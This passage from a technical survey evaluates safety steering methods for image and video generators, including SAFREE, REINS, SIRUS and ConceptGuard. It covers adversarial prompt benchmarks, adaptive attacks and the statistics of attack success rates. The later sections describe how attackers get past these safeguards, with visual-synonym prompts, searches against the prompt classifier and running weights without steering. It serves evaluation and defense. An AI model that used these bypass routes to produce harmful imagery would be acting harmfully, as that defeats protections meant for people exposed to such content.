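Their substitute, Value Sign Flip, works inside the network's attention. Each word in a prompt has a key, which determines how strongly a region of the image responds to it, and a value, which is what the word then contributes to that region. Value Sign Flip adds the negative prompt's words to the ordinary prompt's and reverses the sign of their values:

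Z = softmax(Q·[K⁺, K⁻]ᵀ / √d)·[V⁺, −α·V⁻]

Q comes from the image regions, d is the length of each key, K⁺ and V⁺ come from the prompt, K⁻ and V⁻ come from the negative prompt, and α sets the strength. If α is 1 and a region that looks like a lake gives 40% of its attention to "lake" in the negative prompt, the word's value is added with a weight of −0.4. For a patch of forest that gives it 2%, the weight is only −0.02, so the negative prompt's effect adapts to each region without a separate mask.

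Newer models process image and text as one sequence, so the reversed values would also distort the prompt. Guo and Du therefore keep two copies of the negative prompt and allow only the image tokens to attend to the reversed copy.

A test of Value Sign Flip used 200 difficult pairs of a subject and a part to leave out, such as a bicycle without wheels, with a vision-language model as the judge. The unwanted part was missing from 19.5% of the images with no negative guidance, 30% with CFG on a 28-step model, and 42% or 54.5% with Value Sign Flip, depending on its strength. At the higher strength, the share of images that still showed the main subject fell from 99% to 87%. An image takes about three seconds to generate.

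These tests cover ordinary objects, so they don't show how well the method removes nudity or gore. Removing the wheels from a bicycle may well be harder than adding clothes to a nude figure. But the method fails on nearly half of its test images, so people would need strong evidence that it works on harmful prompts before relying on it for safety.

### Moving older methods to newer models

Na and colleagues tested STG, which adjusts the text embedding, on four newer models using violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell. These are the results at STG's strictest setting. Similarity is one minus the LPIPS distance from the unprotected model's image.

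| Model | Defense success, without → with | Similarity | FID, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.11 → 0.70 | 0.60 | 56.6 → 57.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.12 → 0.68 | 0.57 | 53.7 → 54.9 |
| SDXL | 0.04 → 0.77 | 0.80 | 49.0 → 49.4 |
| LCM, a fast distilled model | 0.02 → 0.80 | 0.48 | 60.9 → 62.3 |

STG still works on these models, but it changes most of the violent pictures a great deal. At a milder setting on FLUX, similarity is 0.85, but defense success is only 0.28.

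The LCM result is hard to reconcile with the result for the 4-step MeanFlow model, where STG barely reduced violence. The MeanFlow experiment may have understated STG's effect because it only tried step sizes up to 1, while Na and colleagues used 2 in some of their tests. STG failed on nudity in the 8-step FLUX test because it makes no change when NudeNet detects no nudity in the clean estimates.

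Modular Energy Steering, which steers the latent using CLIP's gradient, also works on Stable Diffusion 3. Tan and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 0.620 to 0.215 on Ring-A-Bell and from 0.639 to 0.137 on MMA-Diffusion. FID on harmless captions nearly doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26, which they call "slightly degraded". On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method raised FID by only 0.2.

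The CLIP score fell much less, from 32.0 to 31.3, so the pictures still match their captions. The difference in FID may arise because the trigger fires on many harmless images from the newer model, or because the two FID figures come from different numbers of images, which can change FID by this much. Anyone moving the method to a flow model should count how often it triggers on harmless prompts before trusting the other settings.

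Work designed for the newer models has not solved the problem either. *Steering Fields* (2026) steers the velocity and reports less nudity than three erasure methods on FLUX.1 and less than SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3.5. NudeNet still flagged about 37% of its images from Ring-A-Bell prompts on FLUX.1 and 29% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Models released in 2026

All the steering and erasure results in this section come from base models released by 2024, or from faster versions distilled from them. None comes from a generator first released in 2026, such as the one in the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026). The results also cover a narrow range of harms. VESFLOW was tested on nudity and violence in the FLUX family, and its paper makes no claim about self-harm, hate symbols or copyright.

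The formulas should apply to any new flow-matching model whose sampling code is open, but the FID on Stable Diffusion 3 suggests that the same strengths, caps and thresholds may not. Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models because steering requires access to the sampling steps, so any evidence has to come from the companies that host them.

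## Video generators

A video generator removes noise from a latent that holds a whole clip, so the network works on all the frames together. Many steering methods for images therefore carry over with few changes. Whether they make video safe is much less certain, because a sequence of frames can be harmful in ways that a single image can't, and researchers have run far fewer tests on video.

### What time adds

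Some harm in video is visible only in the order of events. If a clip shows one person stirring powder into a glass and another drinking from it, each frame is harmless, but together they depict a poisoning. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *T2VShield* that harm often appears in only a few frames, so a check of sampled frames can easily miss it.

A correction also has to stay consistent from frame to frame, or clothing may appear in one frame and vanish in the next.

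Steering with a detector's gradient takes much more memory for video than for images. A 49-frame clip at 480 × 720 pixels has about 16 times as many pixels as the four images for which Safe Text Embedding Guidance needed 45 GB. The video methods in this section avoid that memory use by changing the text embedding, the network's predictions or its internal activity.

Many video systems also accept a starting image, and a safeguard that edits only the text can't remove anything harmful from it.

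### How SAFREE moves a prompt away from harm

SAFREE is a common point of comparison for both images and video. It starts from a list of unsafe phrases, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography", whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix C. Every combination of those columns belongs to the unsafe subspace. The matrix P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ extracts the part of any embedding that lies inside that subspace, and I − P extracts the rest. The method then works as follows:

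1. For each word in the prompt, average the embeddings of all the other words and measure how far this average lies from the unsafe subspace.
2. Flag the word if that distance is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other words. A large distance means that the prompt becomes safer without the word.
3. Replace each flagged embedding p with Q·(I − P)·p. Here Q projects onto the space spanned by the averages from step 1, which keeps the result close to the original prompt.
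4. Use the edited embeddings for the first t′ sampling steps, then return to the original ones.
5. During those first steps, compare the network's features under the edited and original prompts, and weaken some of the low-frequency components, which carry layout, style and colour.

The edited embedding may not be completely free of the unsafe subspace, because Q can restore a little of what I − P removed.

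Step 4 is supposed to adapt to the prompt:

t′ = 10·sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′))

Here p is the original prompt embedding and p′ is the projected one. The value of t′ is 5 if they point the same way, 7.3 if they are at right angles, and 8.8 if they point in opposite directions. By this formula, SAFREE uses the edited prompt for the first five to nine steps, and the original, unsafe prompt guides the rest of the run. This can work only if the early steps determine what the clip will show.

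For step 5, the text of *SAFREE* says to weaken components that are smaller under the edited prompt than under the original, but the equation weakens those that are larger. The equation is probably right, since the stated aim is to reduce features that the edited prompt accentuates.

### SAFREE's results on video

The SAFREE paper tested two video models, ZeroScope and CogVideoX-5B, on 296 prompts from SafeSora, a collection of prompts and videos labelled for harm. GPT-4o judged each clip safe or unsafe from 16 of its frames. The table gives the share of unsafe clips. The reported percentages imply the number of prompts in each category.

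| Harm | Prompts | ZeroScope, without → with | CogVideoX-5B, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 166 | 71.7% → 50.6% | 80.1% → 59.0% |
| Racism | 45 | 73.3% → 57.8% | 73.3% → 64.4% |
| Sexual content | 33 | 51.5% → 18.2% | 75.8% → 30.3% |
| Animal abuse | 27 | 66.7% → 37.0% | 92.6% → 48.1% |
| Terrorism | 25 | 76.0% → 52.0% | 76.0% → 56.0% |

SAFREE reduced unsafe output in every category, most of all for sexual content. But across all the prompts, it lowered the share of CogVideoX's clips that were unsafe only from 79% to 55%.

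Liang and colleagues found almost no benefit on the same family of models. On 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark of adversarial video prompts in 14 categories, the attack success rate fell only from 55.6% to 55.3%. Those prompts disguise their intent, which may explain part of the difference, but the word list may explain more. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (Chen and Feng, 2026) reports that SAFREE's released code for CogVideoX covers only nudity. If Liang and colleagues ran that code unchanged, it had no unsafe phrases for most of the 14 categories, which include political sensitivity and copyright.

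### Steering the network's internal activity

*Pulling The REINS* (June 2026) presents REINS as the first training-free method of this kind for video, although SAFREE was tested on video in 2024. REINS doesn't change the prompt or the latent. It adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next:

h ← h + λ·δ

To find the direction δ, the researchers generated 500 clips from risky prompts, labelled each as safe or unsafe with a classifier, and recorded the hidden states during the first half of each run. They then looked for the direction most closely related to the labels. With only two labels, their formula reduces to the average hidden state of the safe clips minus that of the unsafe ones, scaled to length 1. The appendix describes combining six components. This requires more detailed labels, presumably the classifier's separate categories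 of harm.

During sampling, REINS adds the vector at a layer near the middle of the network for the first half of the steps. It adds the same vector everywhere in every frame, then rescales each channel to its original size to prevent colour shifts. With classifier-free guidance (CFG), REINS must add the same vector to both predictions, because steering only one damages the picture.

The best strength λ ranged from 5 for one model to 410 for another, so λ should be tuned separately for each model. The choice of layer also matters. Steering very late layers gave a safety rate of 100%, but only because the clips collapsed.

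The tests covered nine models. A reward model compared the visual quality of each steered clip with that of the unsteered one. The results are averages over the models in each group, and a quality score of 50% means that neither version wins more often.

| | Six text-to-video models | Three image-to-video models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe clips, SafeSora | 53% → 75% | 47% → 71% |
| Safe clips, SafeWatch-Bench | 34% → 51% | 6% → 35% |
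| Steered clip looks better, SafeSora | 51% | 15% |
| Steered clip looks better, SafeWatch-Bench | 53% | 37% |

The paper's claim that REINS preserves quality is fair for the text-to-video models on average, but not for the image-to-video models, where the steered clip looked better in only 15% of the SafeSora pairs. This may be because the starting image keeps the clip close to its original content while the steering pushes it away. On SafeWatch-Bench, about half of the steered text-to-video clips and two-thirds of the image-to-video clips were still unsafe.

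The researchers also tried adding a fixed direction to the noisy latent of Wan2.1, an open video model. Small additions had no effect, and large ones turned the clips into noise or a single colour. They conclude that the latent has no simple direction for safety. This result doesn't rule out steering the latent with a detector's gradient, which points in a different direction for each clip and step.

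### Subtracting a concept from the prediction

Chen and Feng's method, SIRUS, is closer to Safe Latent Diffusion. It builds a subspace from several names for the unwanted concept, much as SAFREE does, and removes that part from the prompt's matching words. It then makes a third prediction at each step, using reference texts that name the concept:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + s·[ε(c′) − ε(∅)] − η·w·m

Here c′ is the edited prompt, η sets the strength, and m is a running average of ε(h) − ε(c′), where h comes from the reference texts. A cap limits the size of each push relative to the prompt's own push, either over the whole clip or frame by frame. The weight w starts at 1 and later falls smoothly to 0.

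SIRUS therefore pushes at full strength from the first step, which can introduce the concept it is meant to remove, as early negative prompts can. This risk should be lower for harmless requests, because SIRUS acts only when it finds words that match or resemble the concept.

The push during sampling does much of the work. With it, SIRUS succeeded on 80% of nudity prompts on CogVideoX; without it, on 42%. Success means that an image classifier found nudity in fewer than 4 of 16 sampled frames. This is a lenient rule, since a clip can show nudity in three of those frames and still pass. Chen and Feng also report how many clips showed any nudity, and how often a person who appeared in the unprotected clip was still there:

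| Method on CogVideoX | Success | Nudity in at least one frame | Person still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 80% | 30% | 79% |
| VideoEraser | 52% | 54% | 74% |
| SAFREE | 52% | 58% | 75% |
| T2VUnlearning | 88% | 16% | 33% |

VideoEraser (2025) also edits the prompt's embedding and steers during sampling. T2VUnlearning changes the model's weights, and it gets the best nudity scores partly by removing people from the video. Many of the videos scored as successes would therefore be unacceptable to a service that wants the woman in the prompt to appear clothed.

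SIRUS did about as well on a newer model, Wan2.2, with 74% success on nudity. The tests also covered churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. All of these concepts are visible in a single frame, so the results don't show how SIRUS handles harm that depends on motion.

### When the user supplies the first frame

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how video models respond to a picture and a text given together. It contains 392 such pairs in ten categories: violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm, illegal activities, animal cruelty, copyright, privacy, misinformation, and the depiction of celebrities and politicians.

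One starting frame shows a pair of hands next to a knife. The clip is harmless if the text prompt calls for the hands to chop vegetables, but it shows self-harm if the prompt calls for the person to stab themselves. In both cases, the frame contains nothing that an image filter should reject.

A text filter could still catch the second request, because its words are violent. Other pairs are harder to catch, such as a picture of two presidential candidates with a text request for "these two people" to hug. Neither input is harmful alone, but the clip would show an event that never took place.

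The researchers built the pairs by having GPT-4 write captions for risky scenes and then retrieving matching pictures from a large collection. Suitable pictures were scarce for violence, hate and illegal activities, so they cut individual people out of pictures and pasted them together on a shared background. GPT-4o then wrote prompts for turning each picture into a harmful clip, and people revised the prompts.

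Ma, Liu and colleagues checked the texts with Llama Guard and the pictures with LLaVA-Guard, and report that such filters failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. The filters did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the intent is often clear from the text. Llama Guard caught only 35% of the self-harm requests (9% after translation into Chinese) and none of the misinformation requests.

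GPT-4o also scored the finished clips for harm, and a vision-language model scored how well they matched the text:

| Model | Harm score (lower is safer) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |

All five models tested are now old. The two commercial ones, Kling and Runway, had the lowest harm scores, and both have filters that rejected some of the requests. But Runway's model also had the lowest quality score, and it did poorly on an ordinary request for a video of a woman dancing. A model that can't carry out a harmful instruction will look safe on this test, and may become less safe as it improves.

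### ConceptGuard and T2VShield

A safeguard for video generators that start from a picture and a text prompt has to handle both. ConceptGuard (Ma, Cai et al., 2025) acts mostly before sampling. A detector combines CLIP's embeddings of the picture and text and scores the result against 200 unsafe concepts. If the highest score passes a threshold, an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, removes the top-scoring concept from the starting picture. The system also removes the 15 highest-scoring concepts from the text embedding, much as SAFREE does. The model uses this edited embedding for about the first 13 sampling steps.

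On 100 unsafe requests to CogVideoX, Qwen2.5-VL judged these shares of the clips harmful:

| Safeguard | Harmful clips |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| SAFREE | 80% |
| Image editing alone | 62% |
| Image editing, with random concepts removed | 60% to 68% |
| ConceptGuard | 10% |

Both the picture and the text evidently need treatment, and the detector has to select the right concepts. The comparison with SAFREE is less informative because SAFREE was run on the unedited pictures. SAFREE combined with the same image editing would have been a fairer baseline.

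The training data also leaves out the hardest case, in which a harmless picture and harmless text combine into a harmful clip, such as the two candidates and the hug. In every unsafe example, the picture, the text or both are harmful on their own. ConceptGuard's detector was right 97.6% of the time on its own test set, but that is little evidence of how well it handles harmless inputs that become harmful together.

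The paper gives the detector's threshold as 9.77 but defines the score as a cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1. The code presumably divides the similarity by a temperature before comparing it with the threshold, and a reimplementation would need to do the same.

T2VShield involves no steering, so it also works with closed models. Before sampling, a vision-language model guided by examples of safe and harmful prompts analyzes the prompt's intent, lists its risky elements, rewrites it and checks the new version. After sampling, T2VShield checks the clip as a whole, in segments of about 15 frames and in segments of about 5 frames. An image detector checks the frames, a text classifier classifies an automatic description of each segment, and T2VShield rejects the clip if either one flags anything.

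| System | Before sampling | During sampling | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Edits the text embedding | Uses the edit in early steps; weakens some features | Nothing |
| REINS | Nothing, after a one-time calibration | Shifts hidden states for half the run | Nothing |
| SIRUS | Edits the text embedding | Subtracts the concept | Nothing |
| ConceptGuard | Detects risk; edits the picture and text embedding | Uses the edited embedding in early steps | Nothing |
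| T2VShield | Rewrites the prompt | Nothing | Checks the clip at three lengths |

On the T2VSafetyBench prompts, T2VShield cut the attack success rate from 55.6% to 22.4% on CogVideoX and from 75.5% to 9.1% on the commercial model Kling. It added about 17 seconds per clip in the CogVideoX test. The descriptions could in principle reveal harm that no single frame shows, such as the poisoning.

The system rejects a clip if any segment raises an alarm, so even a low false-alarm rate per segment could block many harmless clips. A 49-frame clip has about 14 segments, even if none of them overlap. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject about 13% of harmless clips.

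Developers describe similar layers. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which introduces a model for editing video in real time, recommends screening prompts and input pictures, using cautious settings for high-risk categories or refusing them, and running a classifier on frames from the beginning, middle and end of each clip. It also suggests reading any text in the video and adding a watermark or a record of origin. Much of this is advice about what a service "can" or "should" do, so it is weak evidence of what any service does. The frame check is also poorly suited to real-time use, because viewers of a live stream see the first frames before the last ones have been produced.

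### How researchers judge a clip

Most judges process only a small sample of a clip's frames. GPT-4o received 16 per clip in SAFREE's test, and the classifier that scored REINS received 8. If harm fills one continuous 5% of a clip and the sampled frames are evenly spaced, at least one lands in the harmful part about 80% of the time with 16 frames, but only 40% with 8.

A classifier that treats each frame separately, as Chen and Feng's does, can miss harm that is only apparent from a sequence of frames. The REINS classifier processes its frames in order, and a vision-language model can compare several at once, so both may recognise such a sequence.

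The judge's instructions also matter. Liang and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a filter on finished clips, and the attack success rate fell only from 55.6% to 47.2%. They also used GPT-4o to judge which attacks had succeeded, so a filter with the same instructions and frames should have removed nearly all of the successful ones. The two checks must have differed in some way. Their human labels give some support to the averages, since people judged 19.6% of T2VShield's clips from Open-Sora harmful, close to the automatic figure of 17.2%.

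There is less evidence for steering video than for steering images. Safe Latent Diffusion's first test used thousands of prompts, whereas SAFREE's video test used 296 and ConceptGuard's used 100. Chen and Feng's percentages suggest that they used about 50 clips per concept. Image researchers share prompt sets such as Ring-A-Bell, but each of the four video steering methods here was tested with a different combination of prompts and judge, so their headline figures can't be used to rank them. SafeGen-Bench would be a useful common test for harm that arises from a picture and a text together, but none of the four papers uses it.

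## Testing against determined misuse

An attack success rate (ASR) is measured on one list of prompts, and each list represents a kind of user. An ASR of 2.5% may be good enough for people who come across nudity by accident but nearly worthless against someone willing to spend an afternoon trying to generate it.

### Whom a test stands for

| Adversary | What they can do | Test that stands for them |
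|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | Send everyday prompts, with no wish to get round anything | Prompts collected from real users |
| Someone who can only query a service | Reword prompts and look at what comes back | Attacks on the running service, with a limit on tries |
| Someone with a copy of the model | Search for harmful prompts on the copy, then send them to the service | Adversarial prompt sets |
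| Someone who knows the safeguard | Search with the safeguard switched on | An adaptive test |
| Someone who holds the weights and runs them | Generate images without any steering code | None, since there is no steering left to test |

In this table, "white-box" can describe two different kinds of attacker. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary with up to white-box access to the generator's parameters. But it also assumes that an operator runs the model with the safeguard on, so the adversary can use the weights only to work out better prompts. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the steering out, so no attack success rate (ASR) for steering applies to them.

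Even for ordinary users, the results are less settled than the first tests of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) suggested. In those tests, SLD's Max setting cut the share of inappropriate images from sexual prompts from 35% to 6%. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran SLD on their own selection of sexual prompts from the same benchmark, and Max cut the unsafe share only from 73% to 45%. Their prompts were evidently harder and they used a different classifier, but the relative reduction still fell from 83% to 38%. For political images, the unsafe share was 33% with no safeguard and 25% with the Strong setting, and Max did no better, at 26%. This is unsurprising because SLD's standard list of harms doesn't mention politics.

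People who can only query a service can often get harmful images using plain language. Huang and colleagues tested "visual synonym" prompts, which sound harmless but lead the model to produce a harmful picture. With no safeguard, 98% of the nudity prompts succeeded. SLD's Strong setting lowered that to 55%, and SAFREE lowered it to 44%. Both worked much better on violence, cutting the success rate from 65% to 5% and 8%, respectively.

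The nudity figures are hard to compare with those from other studies because Huang and colleagues set their detector to flag bare feet, armpits and bellies as well. A safeguard that changed a nude person into one wearing a bikini would still count as having failed.

### The adversarial prompt sets

Most published results for steering rest on four sets:

- P4D holds prompts, mostly for sexual images, that an automated search found.
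- Ring-A-Bell holds prompts for nudity and violence that can look neutral to a reader but resemble explicit ones to the text encoder.
- MMA-Diffusion holds 1,000 prompts that lead to nudity without explicit sexual wording.
- UnlearnDiffAtk comes from research on models that had supposedly unlearned a concept, and its prompts aim to bring the concept back.

All four stand for someone who prepared prompts in advance and did not adapt them to the safeguard under test.

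### How steering does on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The next table brings together two papers' results. Both used NudeNet to judge the images. P4D is missing from one of them.

| Paper | Safeguard | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | None | – | 0.797 | 0.962 | 0.809 |
| | SLD | – | 0.481 | 0.881 | 0.629 |
| | SLD with Safety-Guided Flow | – | 0.228 | 0.297 | 0.353 |
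| | SLD with Decoupled Safety Control | – | 0.089 | 0.169 | 0.060 |
| | SAFREE | – | 0.278 | 0.601 | 0.353 |
| | SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | – | 0.051 | 0.423 | 0.164 |
| | SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control | – | 0.025 | 0.167 | 0.137 |
| Tan and colleagues | None | 0.934 | 0.747 | 0.952 | 0.676 |
| | SAFREE | 0.404 | 0.088 | 0.590 | 0.254 |
| | Modular Energy Steering, CLIP | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
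| | Modular Energy Steering, vision-language model | 0.112 | 0.013 | 0.115 | 0.078 |

SLD alone barely helps against MMA-Diffusion. With the Decoupled Safety Control add-on, SLD and SAFREE score almost the same on that set, at 0.169 and 0.167, although their scores are far apart without it. So most of the protection there seems to come from the add-on, and the choice of underlying safeguard hardly matters.

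MMA-Diffusion is also the best set for comparing the two papers, because their figures for the unprotected model and for SAFREE nearly agree. On this set, Modular Energy Steering with a vision-language model (0.115) looks somewhat better than SAFREE with the add-on (0.167). That ranking is uncertain, though, because Tan and colleagues' two results for the CLIP version on the same set differ by more than this 0.052 gap.

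The add-on seems to work on Stable Diffusion 3 too. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports that it lowers SAFREE's Ring-A-Bell rate from 0.278 to 0.038. The 0.278 matches SAFREE's figure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake. Tan and colleagues list 0.430 for the same model and safeguard.

The ASCG results are in a separate table because Kil and colleagues grade images with Qwen3-VL and count partial nudity as a successful attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of images with full nudity.

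| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5%, 74.7% | 55.6%, 43.0% | 22.8%, 76.8% |
| SLD Max | 57.0%, 31.6% | 87.3%, 6.3% | 49.0%, 46.1% |
| ASCG | 83.5%, 8.9% | 88.7%, 9.9% | 59.0%, 40.7% |
| SAFREE | 77.2%, 12.7% | 90.1%, 2.1% | 75.5%, 20.2% |
| SAFREE with ASCG | 87.3%, 7.6% | 91.5%, 1.4% | 79.9%, 16.8% |

ASCG beats SAFREE by five images on Ring-A-Bell. On MMA-Diffusion, two in five of ASCG's images still show full nudity, twice SAFREE's share. Combining the two methods gives the highest success rate on every set, but NudeNet's results support this only on MMA-Diffusion, where the share of images flagged falls from 34.8% with SAFREE alone to 24.9% with the combination. On the other two sets, NudeNet flags one or two more images with the combination than with SAFREE alone.

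### Results from rival teams

Teams with competing methods have re-run the older safeguards and got much worse results. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that attacks on SLD's Medium setting had a success rate of 100% with Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts, 97% with P4D and 91% with MMA-Diffusion. For the Max setting, the rates were 81%, 91% and 85%.

Qi and colleagues generated three images per prompt, which may inflate these numbers. If one harmful image out of three is enough to count, a safeguard that fails on half of all images fails on 87.5% of prompts. But they also measured how much explicit content SLD removed overall. On Ring-A-Bell, the figure for the Medium setting, the usual default, was −24%, meaning that NudeNet found more nudity with the safeguard than without it.

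Researchers have little reason to tune the methods they compare with their own. Huang and colleagues ran every competing method with its default settings and left out SLD's Max setting because it damages images too much. Their figures are a fair guide to SLD's performance with default settings, but not to the best it can do.

### Why replaying a list is a weak test

Write q for the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful image with the safeguard on. A fixed list of n prompts measures an average:

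ASR = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

An adversary cares about the highest q they can find. If two prompts out of 100 always work and the other 98 never do, the ASR is 2%, but anyone who knows those two prompts gets a harmful image every time. An adaptive test searches for such prompts while the safeguard is running.

Old prompts can also stop working for reasons that have little to do with safety. A search tuned them to one model, so almost any disturbance may make them fail. Huang and colleagues' safeguard, AEGIS, steers a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words and image regions. As a control, they steered randomly chosen heads instead. The ASR for nudity fell to 0.01 or less on all four sets they tried, which would have beaten AEGIS on ASR alone. But the random steering had broken the model, and FID on harmless captions rose from 69 to 260.

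SAFREE's developers selected the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts that most later papers use, and SAFREE's reported ASR on them is between 0.09 and 0.28. Huang and colleagues instead used Ring-A-Bell's method to make new prompts from 95 nudity prompts, and SAFREE's ASR rose to 0.77. Their broad definition of nudity must explain some of the increase, but it can't easily explain all of it, because under the same definition SAFREE's ASR on MMA-Diffusion was 0.38, well below the 0.59 and 0.60 in the table above. Na and colleagues also found a higher ASR, 0.64, on the 95 released prompts. SAFREE's good results on this benchmark seem to depend a lot on the particular 79 prompts.

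### The adaptive tests

Adaptive tests exist for at least three safeguards: SafeGuider, PromptSafe and AEGIS. In each case, the safeguard's developers ran the test. None of the three is guidance in the strict sense of changing the score or the predicted noise at each sampling step.

SafeGuider checks the prompt's embedding with a small classifier and, if the prompt looks unsafe, edits it before sampling starts. Qi and colleagues gave their adversary full knowledge of the generator and the safeguard, and counted an attack as successful only if it got past the classifier and produced nudity. For attacks that started from P4D prompts, the success rate rose from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. Those percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, so the rise was probably from one prompt to four.

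When the search optimized only for getting past the classifier, 7.3% of prompts passed, but only 13% of those produced nudity. The paper's plausible explanation is that a prompt has to lose its harmful meaning to pass the classifier, so the picture loses it too.

I2P's ordinary-sounding sexual prompts might have been a better starting point than P4D, since 5.5% of them passed the classifier without any search. Qi and colleagues also got past SafeGuider by altering the embedding directly. They set this attack aside because no typed prompt could produce that embedding, which is reasonable for a service that accepts only text.

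PromptSafe adds trained vectors to the prompt's embedding, and a gate sets their strength according to how toxic the prompt seems. Jing and colleagues tried two attacks. Interfering with the training of the vectors raised the share of unsafe outputs from 6.25% to 9.13%, but a user of a hosted service cannot do this. Interfering with the gate's input raised the share to 11.00%.

The gate's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99% to 70%, and its average toxicity score for them fell from 0.99 to 0.59. At a score of 0.59, the gate still applies the vectors at 59% of full strength, which may be why the number of unsafe images rose so little. Results for harmless prompts also got worse, because the gate began to rate them as risky.

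AEGIS is the closest to classifier guidance because it acts during sampling. It pushes the output of selected attention heads away from their response to a harmful reference text. Huang and colleagues tested it against an adversary with full knowledge who searched for prompts that would not strongly activate those heads. They report that the attack success rate stayed "near zero" throughout.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The search rewarded low activity in the heads and closeness to the original prompt, but it didn't reward harmful pictures, as Qi and colleagues' search did. More importantly, AEGIS has an ASR of 0.09 for nudity on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, which require no knowledge of AEGIS. An adaptive adversary could send those prompts, so for nudity, at least, an adaptive rate near zero means that the attack was worse than the fixed list. On FLUX.1, AEGIS let through 48% of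 the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts and 40% of the visual synonyms.

None of this applies to a method like Modular Energy Steering. SafeGuider's adversary has to fool a text-only classifier, whereas an adversary facing Modular Energy Steering would need harmful images that CLIP or a vision-language model rates as safe while they form, which may be easier or harder. The main results for Modular Energy Steering, ASCG and Decoupled Safety Control all come from fixed lists of prompts, which the Decoupled Safety Control paper acknowledges as a limitation.

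One failed attack doesn't show that a safeguard will withstand others, and the people who just built it have little reason to keep trying after the first failure. An outside team does have a reason, but it needs a version it can run, and Decoupled Safety Control was published without code.

### Two harmful images in 79

SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control has an ASR of 0.025 on Ring-A-Bell. The set has 79 prompts, so that is two harmful images. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate:

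[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is 2/79, n is 79 and z is 1.96. The interval's centre is 4.7% and its half-width is 4.0 points, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 8.8%. (The more familiar recipe, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.9% to 6.0%, and a negative rate is impossible.)

Modular Energy Steering's best version produced one harmful image in 79, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 6.8%. That sample is too small to rank the two methods. Even with no harmful images in 79, a true rate of up to about 5% would be plausible.

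Estimates are much more precise with the thousand prompts of MMA-Diffusion. *Decoupled Safety Control* gives intervals for the add-on's ASR of 14.5% to 19.0% with SAFREE and 14.7% to 19.2% with SLD. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison with Safety-Guided Flow, the add-on's ASR is lower by 22 to 29 percentage points on SAFREE and by 10 to 16 on SLD, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain its lead.

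These intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. They assume that the prompts are independent random draws, but one search procedure may have produced hundreds of prompts that share a single trick. They also assume that the judge's labels are correct. With Safety-Guided Flow on SLD, the interval from NudeNet's labels is 27% to 33%, while human labellers put the rate at 44%.

### Fifty tries

People who want a harmful image don't stop at one attempt. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

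1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 2.5% and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%. The next table gives the same calculation for both ends of the interval from 2 in 79, and for SAFREE plus the add-on, tested on MMA-Diffusion.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 7% | 30% | 75% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 72% | 99% |
| 8.8% | 60% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 16.7% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

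So "two in 79" could mean that 50 tries succeed less than a third of the time or almost always.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose two of the 79 prompts always work and the other 77 never do. The ASR is still 2.5%, but someone who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 50 times has a 2.5% chance of success, not the 72% that independent attempts would give. Someone who tries 50 different prompts from the list has an 87% chance, and someone who already knows one of the two working prompts needs only one attempt.

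Ziv and Sharif's erasure method for fast models let through nudity in 3.2% to 5.3% of single images, depending on the model. If each image failed independently, 15% to 24% of prompts would produce at least one failure in five images. Ziv and Sharif measured 12% to 19%, so failures cluster somewhat on certain prompts.

If adversaries learn from near misses, their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first, and the formula underestimates the risk. A service can reduce that risk by limiting requests or closing accounts. To help decide which users to restrict, it can count how often each user's prompts trigger the steering safeguard, even when every finished image looks fine.

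### What a credible test report should contain

1. A description of the adversary: what they can access, what they know about the safeguard, and how many tries and how much computing time they get.
2. The model, sampler, number of steps and seeds, and every setting of the safeguard, including the words it steers away from. The report should also mention any other filter that was running.
3. The source and size of each prompt set, the reasons for dropping any prompts, and the unprotected model's rate on exactly the same prompts.
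4. Counts with intervals, such as "2 of 79, 0.7% to 8.8%", for each kind of harm separately. A result for nudity shouldn't stand in for violence.
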